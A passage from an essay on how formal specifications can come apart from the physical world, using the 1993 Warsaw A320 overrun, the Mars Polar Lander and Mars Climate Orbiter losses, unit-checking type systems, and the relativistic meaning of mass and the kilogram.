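The pilots can stop the aircraft only if the first assumption holds, and the second keeps the spoilers locked in flight. Pilots worked from a simpler description in the operating manual. Ladkin (1995), in *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System*, quotes the manual as saying that the spoilers extend "At MLG [main landing gear] touch down". On an ordinary landing, the manual's phrase and the formula identify nearly the same moment, so a pilot has no reason to notice that they differ.

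### Nine seconds on the runway

A cold front was crossing the airport as the flight approached. The control tower reported a light wind, mostly from ahead, and warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The crew added 20 knots to their approach speed as a precaution, which Lufthansa's manual allowed. By touchdown the wind had swung round behind them, and the flight recorder shows a tailwind of 18 knots, above the limit of 10. Heavy rain had left an uneven layer of water on the runway, up to several millimetres deep. The pilot banked slightly to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right wheels touched first.

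| Seconds after first contact | Metres along the 2,800 m runway | Ground speed, knots | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | 170 | Right strut compresses |
| 3 | 1,028 | 164 | Nose wheel touches |
| 4 | 1,113 | 164 | Crew have the reverser levers at full |
| 9 | 1,525 | 154 | Left strut compresses, unlocking spoilers and reversers |
| 11 | 1,680 | 148 | Spoilers fully up |
| 12 | 1,756 | 144 | Reversers begin to move |
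| about 13 | 1,830 | 136 | Wheel brakes begin to work |
| 14 | 1,900 | 132 | Reversers at full power |
| 31 | 2,800 | 72 | Aircraft leaves the runway |
| 34 | 2,890 | 58 | Aircraft hits an embankment |

The pilot had tried the wheel brakes right after the first contact and, when nothing happened, called on the other pilot to help. The aircraft used more than a quarter of the runway before the left strut compressed. It then ran off the end, slid over an earth bank and caught fire. The captain, in the right-hand seat, died, as did one passenger, who was overcome by smoke. The other 63 passengers got out.

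Lift from the wings delayed the compression of the struts. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimates that at an airspeed of 152 knots the wings were still supporting 51.5 of the aircraft's roughly 59 tonnes. That left 7.3 tonnes on the wheels, enough to compress one strut but well short of the 12.6 tonnes needed to compress both. Even with its wings level, the aircraft would have had to slow for about four seconds before both struts could compress. The left strut took longer because the crew were still holding one wing high.

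The spoiler formula joined two conditions with "or", so wheel speed alone should have been enough to satisfy it. The wheels only had to reach a speed equivalent to less than half the aircraft's speed over the ground. But a tyre can ride up on a film of water, which engineers call aquaplaning, and then the runway hardly turns it. Leyman points out that a light load, worn tyres and a flooded runway are ideal conditions for this. The excess lift that kept the left strut from compressing also lightened the load on the wheels, which helped to keep them from spinning up.

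The domain assumption that failed was that a landed aircraft soon presses on both struts or spins both sets of wheels. The computers never released the spoilers in the air, so the converse assumption held. The commission found the aircraft serviceable, and the braking logic worked as its designers had specified.

The formula only partly explains the accident. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and said design features of the aircraft had also affected what the crew could do. It thought breaking off the landing was justified and still possible. Leyman calculates that the A320 would have stopped after 2,745 metres, just before the end of the runway, if it had used the rule of the larger A330, for which one main gear and the nose gear are enough. It would also have stopped in time, after 2,225 metres, if the crew had kept to Lufthansa's limits for airspeed and tailwind, because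 both struts would then have compressed promptly.

These calculations also reveal an assumption that the pilots will not land too fast. By Leyman's estimate, the logic works at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20, which left a margin of only 3 knots in gusty weather, and Airbus's own manual allowed 15. Flight 2904 crossed the start of the runway nearly 30 knots too fast. Anyone deducing from the formula that the aircraft could stop would have had to write down a maximum speed, and could then have compared it with the manuals.

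The concept "on the ground" may also have splintered. During those nine seconds the aircraft had wheels on the runway, but its wings were carrying most of its weight and it could still have taken off again. A pilot who wants to brake would say it had landed, but the answer is less obvious for a designer who must decide when to destroy the lift needed for a second landing attempt, and a better sensor would not settle it. The investigators had a related difficulty, because the recorder registered the left wheels' touchdown from the same compression of the strut, and the left tyres may have brushed the runway earlier.

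### A touchdown signal high above Mars

Six years later, NASA probably lost a spacecraft to the opposite error. Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It turned to enter the atmosphere, which pointed its antenna away from Earth as planned, and it never made contact again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a board to investigate the loss.

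The lander had three legs, which unfolded about 1,500 metres up while it was still on its parachute. Each leg had a magnetic sensor that signalled when the foot touched the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or they might tip the lander over, so the software was designed to stop them as soon as any leg signalled contact. To guard against stray signals, it read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and required two "touchdown" readings in a row.

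Unfolding a leg jolted its sensor, which then gave a false signal that typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds in tests. A false signal shorter than 10 milliseconds can never produce two readings in a row, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always does. Between those lengths, the result depends on when the signal starts. A 16-millisecond signal produces two readings in a row for six out of every ten possible starting moments. JPL's board reports two tests on a similar lander under conditions like those on Mars. One leg produced a false touchdown in the first test and two legs did in the second, so a landing would have failed in either case.

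A false signal at 1,500 metres would have been harmless if the software had forgotten it. Instead, the software stored the result of each sensor's readings in a variable called Indicator State. Two "touchdown" readings set it to true, and nothing set it back to false. The engines stopped when three conditions held together:

Indicator State is true, and the sensor is marked good, and shutdown is enabled.

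The software enabled shutdown when the radar detected a height of 40 metres. Just before that, it checked for broken sensors by reading each one's two latest values and rejecting any sensor that was already signalling touchdown. This test would catch a sensor that had stuck on, but a sensor that had given a false signal a minute earlier passed because it was working correctly by then.

| Moment | Sensor reads "touchdown" | Indicator State | Sensor marked good | Shutdown enabled |
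|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs unfold | No | False | Yes | No |
| Legs unfold, about 1,500 m | Yes, for a few hundredths of a second | True | Yes | No |
| Rest of the descent to 40 m | No | True | Yes | No |
| Radar detects 40 m | No | True | Yes | Yes, so the engines stop |

At 40 metres the lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second. Gravity on Mars adds about 3.7 metres per second each second, so the speed at the surface would have been the square root of 13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40, or nearly 22 metres per second (about 80 km/h). The lander was designed to touch down at 2.4 metres per second.

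JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) calls the early shutdown the most probable cause and describes the evidence as compelling. No flight data confirm this, because the project had saved money by not having the lander send data during its descent. The board listed six other plausible failures, among them a slope too steep to land on and a hole in the heat shield from a micrometeoroid. Its account of what the software would do after a false signal is well supported, because engineers examined the code and tested the legs, but it could only infer that the lander was still working when it reached 40 metres.

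### How the requirement went missing

Engineers knew about the false signals. A test of the leg on 16 June 1997 had shown one. Two weeks later a group reviewed the touchdown software line by line, but nobody mentioned the false signals, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there.

The requirements for the whole spacecraft did contain a safeguard. The lander had to start reading its sensors before it entered the atmosphere, to keep the processor's workload constant, but use of the data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface". The project later raised that height to 40 metres. This condition was meant to protect against faulty sensors and possible stray signals, though it mentioned neither. When engineers copied the requirements into the separate software specification, they included everything relevant except this condition. The testers checked the software against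 its own specification, so they never tested for it.

Several later checks also failed to reveal the fault. In June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running, but the sensors' signals did not get through because of a mistake in a wiring drawing. They corrected the wiring and pushed up on the feet to confirm that the sensors now worked, but did not unfold the legs again. After the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, a team of more than 50 senior specialists listed ways the landing could fail. They included a premature touchdown signal, but were satisfied with the contractor's description of the software and its testing. The fault was discovered only after the lander was lost, when an engineer testing the next lander pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines stop later in the test.

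Whether the software met its specification depends on which document counts as the specification. It broke the spacecraft's requirements, because it used data from far above 40 metres. But it exactly met the condition in the software specification, which asked for a landing event based on two consecutive "touchdown" readings from any good sensor and didn't say when the readings had to occur.

### Opposite errors

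| | Warsaw | Mars Polar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| What the program tested | Both struts carry enough weight, or both sets of main wheels turn faster than 72 knots | A sensor now marked good has at some point read "touchdown" twice in a row |
| What people took this to mean | The aircraft is on the ground | The lander is on the ground |
| Value of the test | False | True |
| Truth of the intended meaning | True | False |
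| Consequence | Spoilers and reversers stayed locked | Engines probably stopped 40 metres up |

Nobody had proved mathematically that either program met its specification. Ladkin notes that aviation standards in 1995 required no specific mathematical verification of flight-control software, and the lander's engineers relied on reviews and tests. Neither accident therefore counts against formal verification as such. The accidents matter here because each program did what its specification required, and proving this would not have changed how the sensors' readings related to the ground.

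A formal deduction of the requirement might have helped more than a proof of the code. To deduce "the engines keep firing until touchdown" from the software specification, Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, would have needed the premise that no working sensor signals touchdown twice in a row while the lander is still above the ground. Anyone who had seen the leg test of June 1997 could have said that this premise was false. But the method works only if such a person sees the premise, and the people who tested the legs and those who wrote the software may not have shared what they knew.

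The Mars case is also a purer example of a broken tie than Warsaw, because no refinement of anyone's world model would make a lander on a parachute at 1,500 metres count as standing on Mars. The trouble was partly one of tense. People read Indicator State as "this leg is touching the ground", while the program computed something closer to "this leg's sensor has at some time signalled contact".

### Repairs, and whether more sensors would help

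For the next lander, engineers added one line of code that sets Indicator State to false before each new pair of readings. The variable then reflects only the latest pair, so a jolt at 1,500 metres no longer matters by the time the lander reaches 40 metres. A jolt of 20 milliseconds below 40 metres would still stop the engines. The software therefore still relies on the domain assumption, but only for the last few seconds of the descent, long after the legs have locked into position. NASA cancelled the planned 2001 flight, but the lander flew as Phoenix and touched down safely in 2008.

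The Warsaw commission asked Airbus to consider letting crews use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency regardless of the sensor readings. Such an override would leave the decision to pilots, who can also be wrong. The crew of flight 2904 believed that both main gears were on the runway. Airbus developed a change called phased lift dumping. Leyman, who had heard of it informally, describes it as removing part of the lift immediately on touchdown while keeping enough for the aircraft to take off again. Reducing lift puts more weight on the wheels, which helps to compress the struts and satisfy the original condition. The change works mainly by making the old domain assumption true more often. GSAC's *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996) made the change compulsory in France, and Australia's regulator, CASA, gave operators until the end of September 1997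 to make it.

The other remedy is to add sensors, and its effect depends on how the formula combines them. Requiring every sensor to agree makes false signals of landing rarer but real landings easier to miss, while accepting any one sensor does the reverse. The lander's designers had chosen "any one leg". If they had required all three, the engines would not have stopped in either of the two tests that JPL's board reports. On uneven ground, however, one foot touches first, and the engines would have kept firing while the lander tipped over. At Warsaw, a rule of "either strut" would have released the spoilers at the first contact, but the same rule could release them when a gust drops one wheel onto the runway and the pilot is about to climb away.

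Adding a different kind of sensor helps only if it fails under different conditions, and on the A320 load and wheel speed both failed as signals in the same landing. A radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, is another possible sensor, but the one on flight 2904 read 2 feet both a second before the right wheels touched and five seconds afterwards. A threshold low enough to exclude the first reading would also have excluded the second.

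Designers can also use the pilots' actions as evidence of landing. In a 2008 revision to the A320 family's landing procedures, EASA, the European aviation regulator, explained that the ground spoilers stay retracted if either thrust lever is above idle, and that automatic braking then does not start. This logic guards against the spoilers rising while a pilot is calling for power, but it assumes that a crew who have landed will pull back both levers. In July 2007 an A320 of the Brazilian airline TAM had landed at São Paulo with one lever still in the climb position, according to its flight recorder. The spoilers stayed retracted, the aircraft left the runway at high speed, and 199 people died. Airbus (2010) was still describing changes to the A320's spoiler logic in its safety magazine.

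Even a perfect detector of ground contact could not distinguish an aircraft that has just landed from one accelerating for take-off, because both are on the ground by any definition. In 2020 Canada's transport ministry accepted a recommendation from the Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board about the Airbus A220, whose spoilers could extend by themselves during take-off if the engines were giving too little power.

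## The unit error that destroyed Mars Climate Orbiter

Mars Climate Orbiter fired its main engine on 23 September 1999 to go into orbit around Mars. Its signal vanished behind the planet 49 seconds earlier than predicted and did not come back. NASA had planned to use the orbiter to relay data to Earth from Mars Polar Lander, which reached Mars ten weeks later. The orbiter's systems had been working normally, but one program on the ground had been writing numbers in pound-force seconds, and another had been reading them as newton seconds.

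### What the thruster file recorded

The orbiter used spinning flywheels to control which way it faced. It had a solar panel on only one side, so the pressure of sunlight tended to turn it, and the wheels had to spin faster and faster to compensate. Small thrusters fired periodically so the wheels could slow down. Each firing also nudged the craft off course, and the navigators at JPL needed to know by how much.

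According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the spacecraft sent data about each thruster firing to Earth, where a program called SM_FORCES calculated the thrusters' effect and wrote it to a file for the navigation software. The file recorded impulse, which is force multiplied by time. An impulse of one newton second changes the speed of a one-kilogram object by one metre per second.

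An interface specification set out the file's layout and units. *Angular Momentum Desaturation File* (Ekelund, 1996) is the version for Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier orbiter with a file of the same name. Each thruster has a line of text in the file, ending with the label "IMPULSE BIT=" and a number. The document specifies newton seconds, but the file gives the number without a unit. The document lists "None" under features for detecting failures.

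SM_FORCES wrote the number in pound-force seconds. A pound-force is the weight of a one-pound mass in standard gravity, so it equals 0.4536 kg × 9.807 m/s², or about 4.45 newtons. The navigation software therefore underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45. The orbiter's own computer did a similar calculation in the right unit.

### From one firing to 170 kilometres

In a sample line of Ekelund's file, one thruster fires 31 pulses of 0.44 newton seconds each. These figures are not flight data, but they are enough to trace the error. Dividing the impulse by the orbiter's mass, 629 kg at launch, gives the change in speed.

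| | Correct file | File with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse per pulse, as written | 0.44000 | 0.09892 |
| Total for 31 pulses | 13.64 | 3.07 |
| Actual unit | Newton seconds | Pound-force seconds |
| Unit the navigation software assumed | Newton seconds | Newton seconds |
| Calculated change in speed | 21.7 mm per second | 4.9 mm per second |

The navigation software would have left out nearly 17 millimetres per second of the craft's change in velocity. If nothing else affected its path, the craft would be about 1.45 km from its calculated position after a day and 145 km after 100 days. The real error did not grow so simply, because firings in different directions can partly cancel and the navigators kept re-estimating the craft's position from radio tracking.

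The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to flip the craft over every day so that the effects of sunlight would cancel out, but they later decided this was unnecessary, and nobody told the navigators.

The last course correction, on 15 September, aimed for a closest approach 226 km above Mars. Over the following week, the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and then to as low as 110 km about an hour before the engine fired. They thought the craft could survive at 80 km. After the loss, they recalculated with the correct units and got 57 km. At that height, the orbiter either broke up in the atmosphere or passed through it and went back into orbit around the Sun.

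### Why nobody acted on the warning signs

For the first four months the files had formatting errors, so the navigators relied on e-mailed notices of when the thrusters had fired. Usable files arrived in April 1999, and within a week it was apparent that they understated the effect of the firings. The cause was hard to find because navigators measure a craft's speed by its Doppler shift, the change in a radio signal's frequency as its source approaches or recedes. This directly reveals only motion along the line to Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly across that line. Even so, estimates based on Doppler data alone consistently put the craft closer to Mars than the other estimates did.

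The navigators raised the discrepancies by e-mail instead of using the project's formal system for reporting anomalies, which would have tracked the problem. They had joined shortly before launch and taken no part in testing the ground software. One navigator and a team leader handled the orbiter, while the wider operations team ran three missions at once.

Shortly before arrival, the team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the orbit, but they had not prepared one and the craft's automatic sequence left no time for it. A different orbit might also have kept the orbiter from being ready in time to support the lander. Four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and two days later the teams had found the factor of 4.45. In the announcement SpaceRef carried as *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, Edward Weiler,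 NASA's head of space science, blamed the agency's failure to detect the error more than the error itself.

### A broken specification and sound arithmetic

SM_FORCES did not meet its specification, whereas the touchdown software on Mars Polar Lander met the specification its programmers had received. An ordinary test of the file against the interface document should have revealed the wrong unit, but NASA found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end.

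The arithmetic in both programs was nevertheless sound. Suppose a thruster pushes with one pound-force, or about 4.45 newtons, for a tenth of a second. Multiplying force by time gives an impulse of 0.1 pound-force seconds, or 0.445 newton seconds. A proof that SM_FORCES always did this multiplication correctly would have been valid in either unit, and so would a proof that the navigation software correctly divided impulse by mass. The error arose because SM_FORCES gave the impulse in pound-force seconds and the navigation software treated the number as newton seconds. Nobody's concept of force had splintered, and multiplying the number by 4.45 would have corrected the error.

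### Units that a compiler can check

Programmers can include part of a number's designation, its unit, in the program. Many programming languages give each value a type, such as "number" or "text", which determines what a program may do with it. The compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, rejects operations whose types do not fit. *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure* (Kennedy, 1997) studies a language in which a number's type includes its unit. A program can add or compare two numbers only if their units are the same. When it multiplies or divides numbers, it also multiplies or divides their units, so metres divided by seconds give metres per second.

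Microsoft added such a system to its language F# in 2008. A programmer can write `13.64<N s>` for an impulse in newton seconds and `3.07<lbf s>` for one in pound-force seconds, and the compiler reports an error if the program tries to add them. Multiplying the second number by `4.448<N/lbf>` converts it to newton seconds, because the pounds-force cancel.

In Microsoft's *Units of Measure in F#*, Kennedy writes that annotations and checks of this kind could "in all likelihood" have prevented the accident. That is plausible if someone had labelled the thruster data correctly and the labels had stayed with the data when it was transferred by file.

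The labelling matters because NASA traced the error to thruster performance data in English units inside SM_FORCES. If a programmer had mistaken these figures for metric ones and typed `<N s>` after them, every later step would have passed the check. Kennedy's theorem that the behaviour of a well-typed program does not depend on the units used implies that no checker of this kind could detect this mistake. For example, a function that squares a length turns 2 metres into 4 square metres, and 200 centimetres into 40,000 square centimetres, which is the same area. Nothing in the program depends on how long a metre is. The result resembles Putnam's permutation, where every sentence kept its truth value although its words stood for different objects.

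The file is a problem because the F# compiler discards units after checking them, which keeps the program fast but means that it runs on numbers without units. Microsoft's *Units of Measure (F#)* explains that a programmer can remove a unit before printing by dividing by 1 of that unit, and attach one to an incoming number by multiplying. If SM_FORCES had divided by `1.0<lbf s>` and the navigation software had multiplied by `1.0<N s>`, both programs would have compiled and the orbiter would still have been lost. A safer design would have both teams write and read the file through one shared routine that accepts and returns only newton seconds. In the slides *Types for Units-of-Measure in F#*, Kennedy reports that users wanted a way to assert the units of external code, and recommends keeping its use under control.

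People can also define a unit wrongly. The sample code in Microsoft's guide defines the newton as kg m/s, which is the unit of impulse, instead of kg m/s². The compiler accepts this definition and would report an error only if a programmer multiplied a mass by an acceleration and correctly called the result a force. Microsoft's *Units of Measure*, a newer version of the guide, has the right definition.

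### Conversion factors

In F#, programmers write conversion factors by hand. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) describes a language that derives them from declarations such as "a yard is 3 feet" and "a foot is 0.3048 metres", and checks that the declarations agree. Allen describes the resulting table of magnitudes as "an exchange-rate table, not a measurement". If someone adds that a yard is 0.9 metres, the checker compares the two routes from yards to metres and rejects the declarations, because 3 × 0.3048 ÷ 0.9 is 1.016 instead of 1. But if the only mistake is to write 0.3084 for the foot, the checker accepts it because no other declaration contradicts it.

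The foot also shows that a unit can splinter. In 1959 the United States and five other countries adopted a common yard, which changed the American yard by two parts per million. Surveyors kept the older foot until the end of 2022, so for six decades there were two exactly defined feet, which differ by about two metres over 1,000 km. If a program labels a surveyor's coordinates only as "feet", it is unclear which foot they are in.

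Unit errors remain common. Allen cites a 2017 study that found inconsistent units in 11 per cent of 213 open-source robotics systems. Many programmers avoid the available remedies because of the work involved. In *Learning units-of-measure from scientific code*, Danish, Allamanis and colleagues report that many users of their Fortran checker find annotating their programs onerous.

### Torque and energy

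Even correct units do not always identify a quantity. If someone pushes with 10 newtons on the end of a one-metre spanner, the turning effect, or torque, is 10 newton metres. Pushing a box one metre along the floor with the same force takes 10 joules of energy. Both units reduce to kg m²/s², so a unit checker lets a program add them, although the sum has no physical meaning. *A Theory of Conversion Relations for Prefixed Units of Measure* (2022) points out that, for the same reason, some tools can convert becquerels, which measure radioactive decays per second, into revolutions per minute.

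*A Discipline of Programming with Quantities* (McKeever, 2022) proposes attaching a name to each quantity, so that the checker rejects the addition of "Torque" to "Work". Multiplication drops these names, because force times length could be either torque or work. McKeever therefore has programmers put each multiplication inside a function that declares which quantity it returns. The checker can then enforce the distinction, but the programmer must still choose the right function.

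Researchers also disagree about what distinguishes torque from energy. *The role of unit systems in expressing and testing the laws of nature* (2019) suggests treating angle as a basic quantity, which would put torque in joules per radian. Multiplying a torque by the angle turned would then give an energy, as it should. But Kennedy regards angle as a pure number because it is the ratio of two lengths. *Magnitudes Reborn* (2019) attributes the difference to geometry, since torque has a direction and work does not, and concludes that the two do not differ in kind. A programming language designer could define any of these accounts exactly, and the compiler would enforce whichever one the designer chose.

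### Where the remaining trust goes

A unit checker does bring part of the grounding inside the formalism. Instead of having to trust every line of code that handles an impulse, engineers can concentrate on the places where numbers enter or leave the program, the unit definitions, and the table of conversion factors. This is a large gain, because these are far fewer and people can inspect them.

A type system checks the unit labels on measurements, not their size, so its users still have to trust the measurements. On Mars Global Surveyor, Demcak (2001) concluded in *MGS AMD Reconstruction* that the recorded impulses should be scaled by 70 to 85 per cent, depending on the date, to fit the radio tracking best. A type system cannot detect a discrepancy like that. The navigators of Mars Climate Orbiter could have made an independent check, because the spacecraft routinely sent its own calculations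 of the velocity changes to Earth, but they did not know this until long after launch. NASA's board thought that comparing these figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the wrong unit.

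## How mass and the kilogram fared when physics changed

A checker of the kind McKeever proposes lets a programmer label a number "Mass", and before 1905 few physicists would have questioned that label. Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity then gave the label more than one natural meaning, though nobody had confused any units.

### One word, several jobs

In Newton's mechanics, a body's mass has five properties. It equals force divided by acceleration, so it measures how hard the body is to speed up or turn. Mass times velocity gives momentum. Every observer finds the same mass, however they are moving. The masses of the parts add up to the mass of the whole, and the total mass of an isolated system never changes.

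These jobs are connected. Suppose someone pushes two blocks that are stuck together. The blocks push on each other with equal and opposite forces, which cancel. The outside force therefore equals the first mass times the acceleration plus the second mass times the same acceleration, so the pair responds like one block with the combined mass. *Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment* (McQueen 2015) examines this textbook derivation and extends it to bodies whose parts accelerate differently. Additivity is thus a theorem of Newton's mechanics and, as Paulson says of theorems, always will be. But Newton's laws turned out to be only approximately true, so the theorem is not exactly true of real blocks.

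The relativistic formulas, which Caruso and Oguri (2026) set out in *Mass in the Light of Special Relativity*, contain the Lorentz factor:

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

A free body with rest mass m and speed v has energy γmc² and momentum γmv, where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Its rest mass is the mass measured by someone moving along with it. Some physicists call γm the relativistic mass. Under this definition, momentum is still mass times velocity, as it was for Newton.

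A car at 30 metres per second has a Lorentz factor (γ) that exceeds 1 by 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. If its rest mass is one tonne, its relativistic mass is greater by 5 billionths of a gram, which no scale could detect. At 0.8 of the speed of light, the square root is √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6, so γ is 1.667 and a body with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.667 kg. At such speeds, neither rest mass nor relativistic mass does everything that Newton's mass did.

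| Job of Newton's mass | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every observer | Yes | No |
| Gives momentum when multiplied by velocity | No | Yes |
| Adds up over the parts of a system | No | Yes, if the parts do not interact |
| Constant for an isolated system as a whole | Yes | Yes |
| Equals force divided by acceleration | No | Only for a push at right angles to the motion |

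The last row is awkward for both. *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change* (Rivadulla, 2004) gives the force needed for an acceleration a as γma across the direction of motion and γ³ma along it. At 0.8 of the speed of light, a 1 kg body therefore resists a push from the side as a 1.67 kg body at rest would, and a push from behind as a 4.63 kg body at rest would. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, defends relativistic mass, arguing that a faster particle resists acceleration more and that mass is the measure of this resistance. The resistance does increase, but by an amount that depends on the direction of the push, so no single number can measure it.

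### The total mass of two balls

Additivity fails even when each part has an undisputed rest mass. McQueen gives the rest mass of a system of free particles in terms of their energies E and momenta p:

M = √((ΣE/c²)² − (Σp/c)²)

The sign Σ means "add up over all the particles". Momenta have directions, so opposite ones cancel.

Suppose two balls, each with a rest mass of 1 kg, fly in opposite directions, each at 0.8 of the speed of light relative to the point midway between them. Their momenta cancel and each contributes 1.667 kg to the energy term, so the pair has a rest mass of 3.33 kg. If they instead fly side by side at that speed, the momentum term is 2.667 kg and the pair's rest mass is √(3.333² − 2.667²), or exactly 2 kg. The rest masses of free particles add up when the particles have the same velocity.

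Light is a more extreme case because each photon has a rest mass of zero. An electron and a positron can collide and become two photons. *The Mass of the Gravitational Field* (2018) points out that the pair of photons has the same rest mass as the original pair of particles, because the rest mass of a system is not the sum of its parts' rest masses. Forces between the parts also matter. An atomic nucleus has less rest mass than its separate constituents, while Caruso and Oguri explain that a proton has far more than its quarks. The rest masses of the three quarks make up only about one per cent of the proton's.

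Special relativity refines Newton's mechanics in Armstrong's sense, since it covers slow bodies at least as well and distinguishes situations that the old model treated alike. Suppose an old rule limits the total mass of two balls to 3 kg. There are at least three natural ways to carry "total mass" over into the refined model. The table gives their values when the balls are slow, and when they fly apart as above, for an observer at the midpoint and for one riding on a ball.

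| Meaning of "total mass" | Slow balls | Fast balls, seen from the midpoint | Fast balls, seen from one ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the balls' rest masses | 2 kg | 2 kg | 2 kg |
| Rest mass of the pair | 2 kg | 3.33 kg | 3.33 kg |
| Sum of the balls' relativistic masses | 2 kg | 3.33 kg | 5.56 kg |

The fast balls comply with the rule on the first reading and break it on the other two. People applying the rule could know every number in the table and still not know which one the rule refers to.

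Later physics describes matter and radiation with fields, quantities that have a value at every point of space and time. Duerr and Pitts (2026), in *From Mass to Energy-Momentum*, argue that mass is no longer fundamental in field theory. Energy-momentum replaces it, and a system's rest energy serves some of its old purposes. A single pulse of light has no rest energy, because no observer can travel along with it. The theory fixes the total energy-momentum of an isolated system, but several formulas for its density give the same total. If the rule had limited the mass in the left half of a container, it could therefore splinter again, even after somebody had settled on rest mass.

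### What Newton's word referred to

Philosophers have argued about which of these quantities Newton meant by "mass". Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend thought he meant neither. On their view, the word's reference changed with the theory, so nobody can strictly derive Newton's mechanics from Einstein's, even for slow bodies.

Hartry Field proposed a subtler answer in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973). He argues that Newton's word "mass" partially denoted both relativistic mass and rest mass but, in a phrase Rivadulla quotes, "didn't fully (or determinately) denote either". Newtonians believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass, and that a body's mass is the same for every observer, which is true of rest mass. Field finds nothing in their use of the word that makes one belief count for more than the other. If the word referred to nothing,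 even their claim that the sun has more mass than the earth would not be true.

An old sentence about mass then counts as true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither true nor false. "The sun has more mass than the earth" is true. "Momentum is mass times velocity" and "mass is the same for every observer" are neither. But joining those two with "and" makes a false sentence, because on each reading one half is false. Field's indeterminacy is milder than Putnam's because physicists can list the sentences that are true on one reading and false on the other.

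In *Against Indeterminacy* (1977), John Earman and Arthur Fine reply that the evidence strongly favours rest mass. Rivadulla agrees, because rest mass, like mass as Newton conceived it, belongs to the body itself and does not vary with the observer. The formula for momentum, mass times velocity, can also be made to fit rest mass if the body's travel time is measured on a clock moving with it. At 0.8 of the speed of light, a body covers 0.8 light-seconds while a laboratory clock advances one second and the travelling clock advances 0.6 seconds. Dividing the distance by the travelling clock's time gives 1.333 times the speed of light. Multiplying that by a rest mass of 1 kg gives the same momentum as multiplying the relativistic mass, 1.667 kg, by the ordinary velocity.

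This keeps a single meaning for "mass" but gives "velocity" two, since distance can now be divided by the time on either clock. Newton had no reason to distinguish them. *Relativistic frameworks and the case for (or against) incommensurability* (2018) argues that looking at mass alone does not settle the dispute between Kuhn and the physicists, and the shift of ambiguity from "mass" to "velocity" is a good reason to agree.

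McQueen explains the physicists' preference by Lewis's idea that words refer to natural properties where possible. Rest mass has the same value for every observer, as the most basic properties do, so physicists kept the word "mass" for it and gave up additivity. This is a convincing account of how physicists use the word now, but weaker evidence about how Newton used it. He introduced mass as the "quantity of matter", and it seems obvious that two lumps together contain the sum of the matter in each.

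Papineau (1996) points out in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that the definitions of theoretical terms are usually imprecise without doing any harm. People can disagree about which of Newton's principles define mass so long as the same quantity satisfies them all. They need to tighten the definition only when different choices pick out different quantities.

Even if Earman and Fine are right that "mass" refers to rest mass, an engineer may need relativistic mass. The magnetic field needed to keep a charged particle on a circle of a given size is proportional to the particle's momentum. Suppose an old manual says to calculate momentum by multiplying mass by velocity. If the engineer uses rest mass for a particle moving at 0.8 of the speed of light, the field will be 60 per cent of the necessary strength and the particle will hit the wall. A physicist who wants to identify the particle needs its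 rest mass.

### A cylinder that always weighed one kilogram

The definition of the unit of mass seemed to avoid all this. From 1889 the kilogram was the mass of one cylinder of platinum and iridium, 39 millimetres high and 39 across, which the International Bureau of Weights and Measures keeps in a vault at Sèvres, near Paris. Relativity hardly affected this definition, because warming the cylinder by one degree adds energy and therefore rest mass, but only about 1.5 trillionths of a gram.

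The metal cylinder that defined the kilogram caused more trouble than the changes in theory did. The Bureau kept several official copies of the cylinder, and member countries had their own. When the Bureau compared the copies with the original between 1988 and 1992, it found that most had gained mass relative to the original over the century, by about 50 micrograms on average. That is 5 parts in 100 million, which is far too little to matter in a shop but easily measured with a good balance.

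By definition, the cylinder had a mass of exactly one kilogram in both 1889 and 1992, so its apparent loss of 50 micrograms meant that everything else had become heavier when measured in kilograms. A 59-tonne airliner would have gained 3 grams, and Planck's constant, whose unit includes the kilogram, would also have increased. If somebody had filed a whole gram off the cylinder, the definition would still have been exact, but every other object in the world would have become a tenth of a per cent heavier.

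Ludwig Wittgenstein had similarly remarked that the standard metre bar in Paris is the one thing people can describe neither as a metre long nor as not a metre long. Kripke objected that the bar only picks out a certain length, and could itself have been longer or shorter. On Kripke's view, "the cylinder lost mass" makes sense, and might mean that atoms had left the metal. But comparing cylinders could not show whether the original had lost mass or the copies had gained it, and nobody could report the loss as a number of kilograms.

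Even "the mass of this cylinder" had to be specified more precisely. The cylinder gained up to a microgram a year from dirt in the air, so in 1989 the committee that supervises the Bureau ruled that the definition meant the cylinder's mass immediately after cleaning. The prescribed method was to rub it with a chamois leather soaked in ether and alcohol, then wash it with steam.

### Planck's constant instead

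In November 2018 the member states voted to replace the cylinder, with effect from 20 May 2019. The new definition fixes Planck's constant, h, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ kg m²/s. This constant relates a photon's energy E to its frequency f by E = hf. Other definitions had already fixed the second, by a frequency of caesium atoms, and the metre, by the speed of light, so fixing h determines the size of the kilogram.

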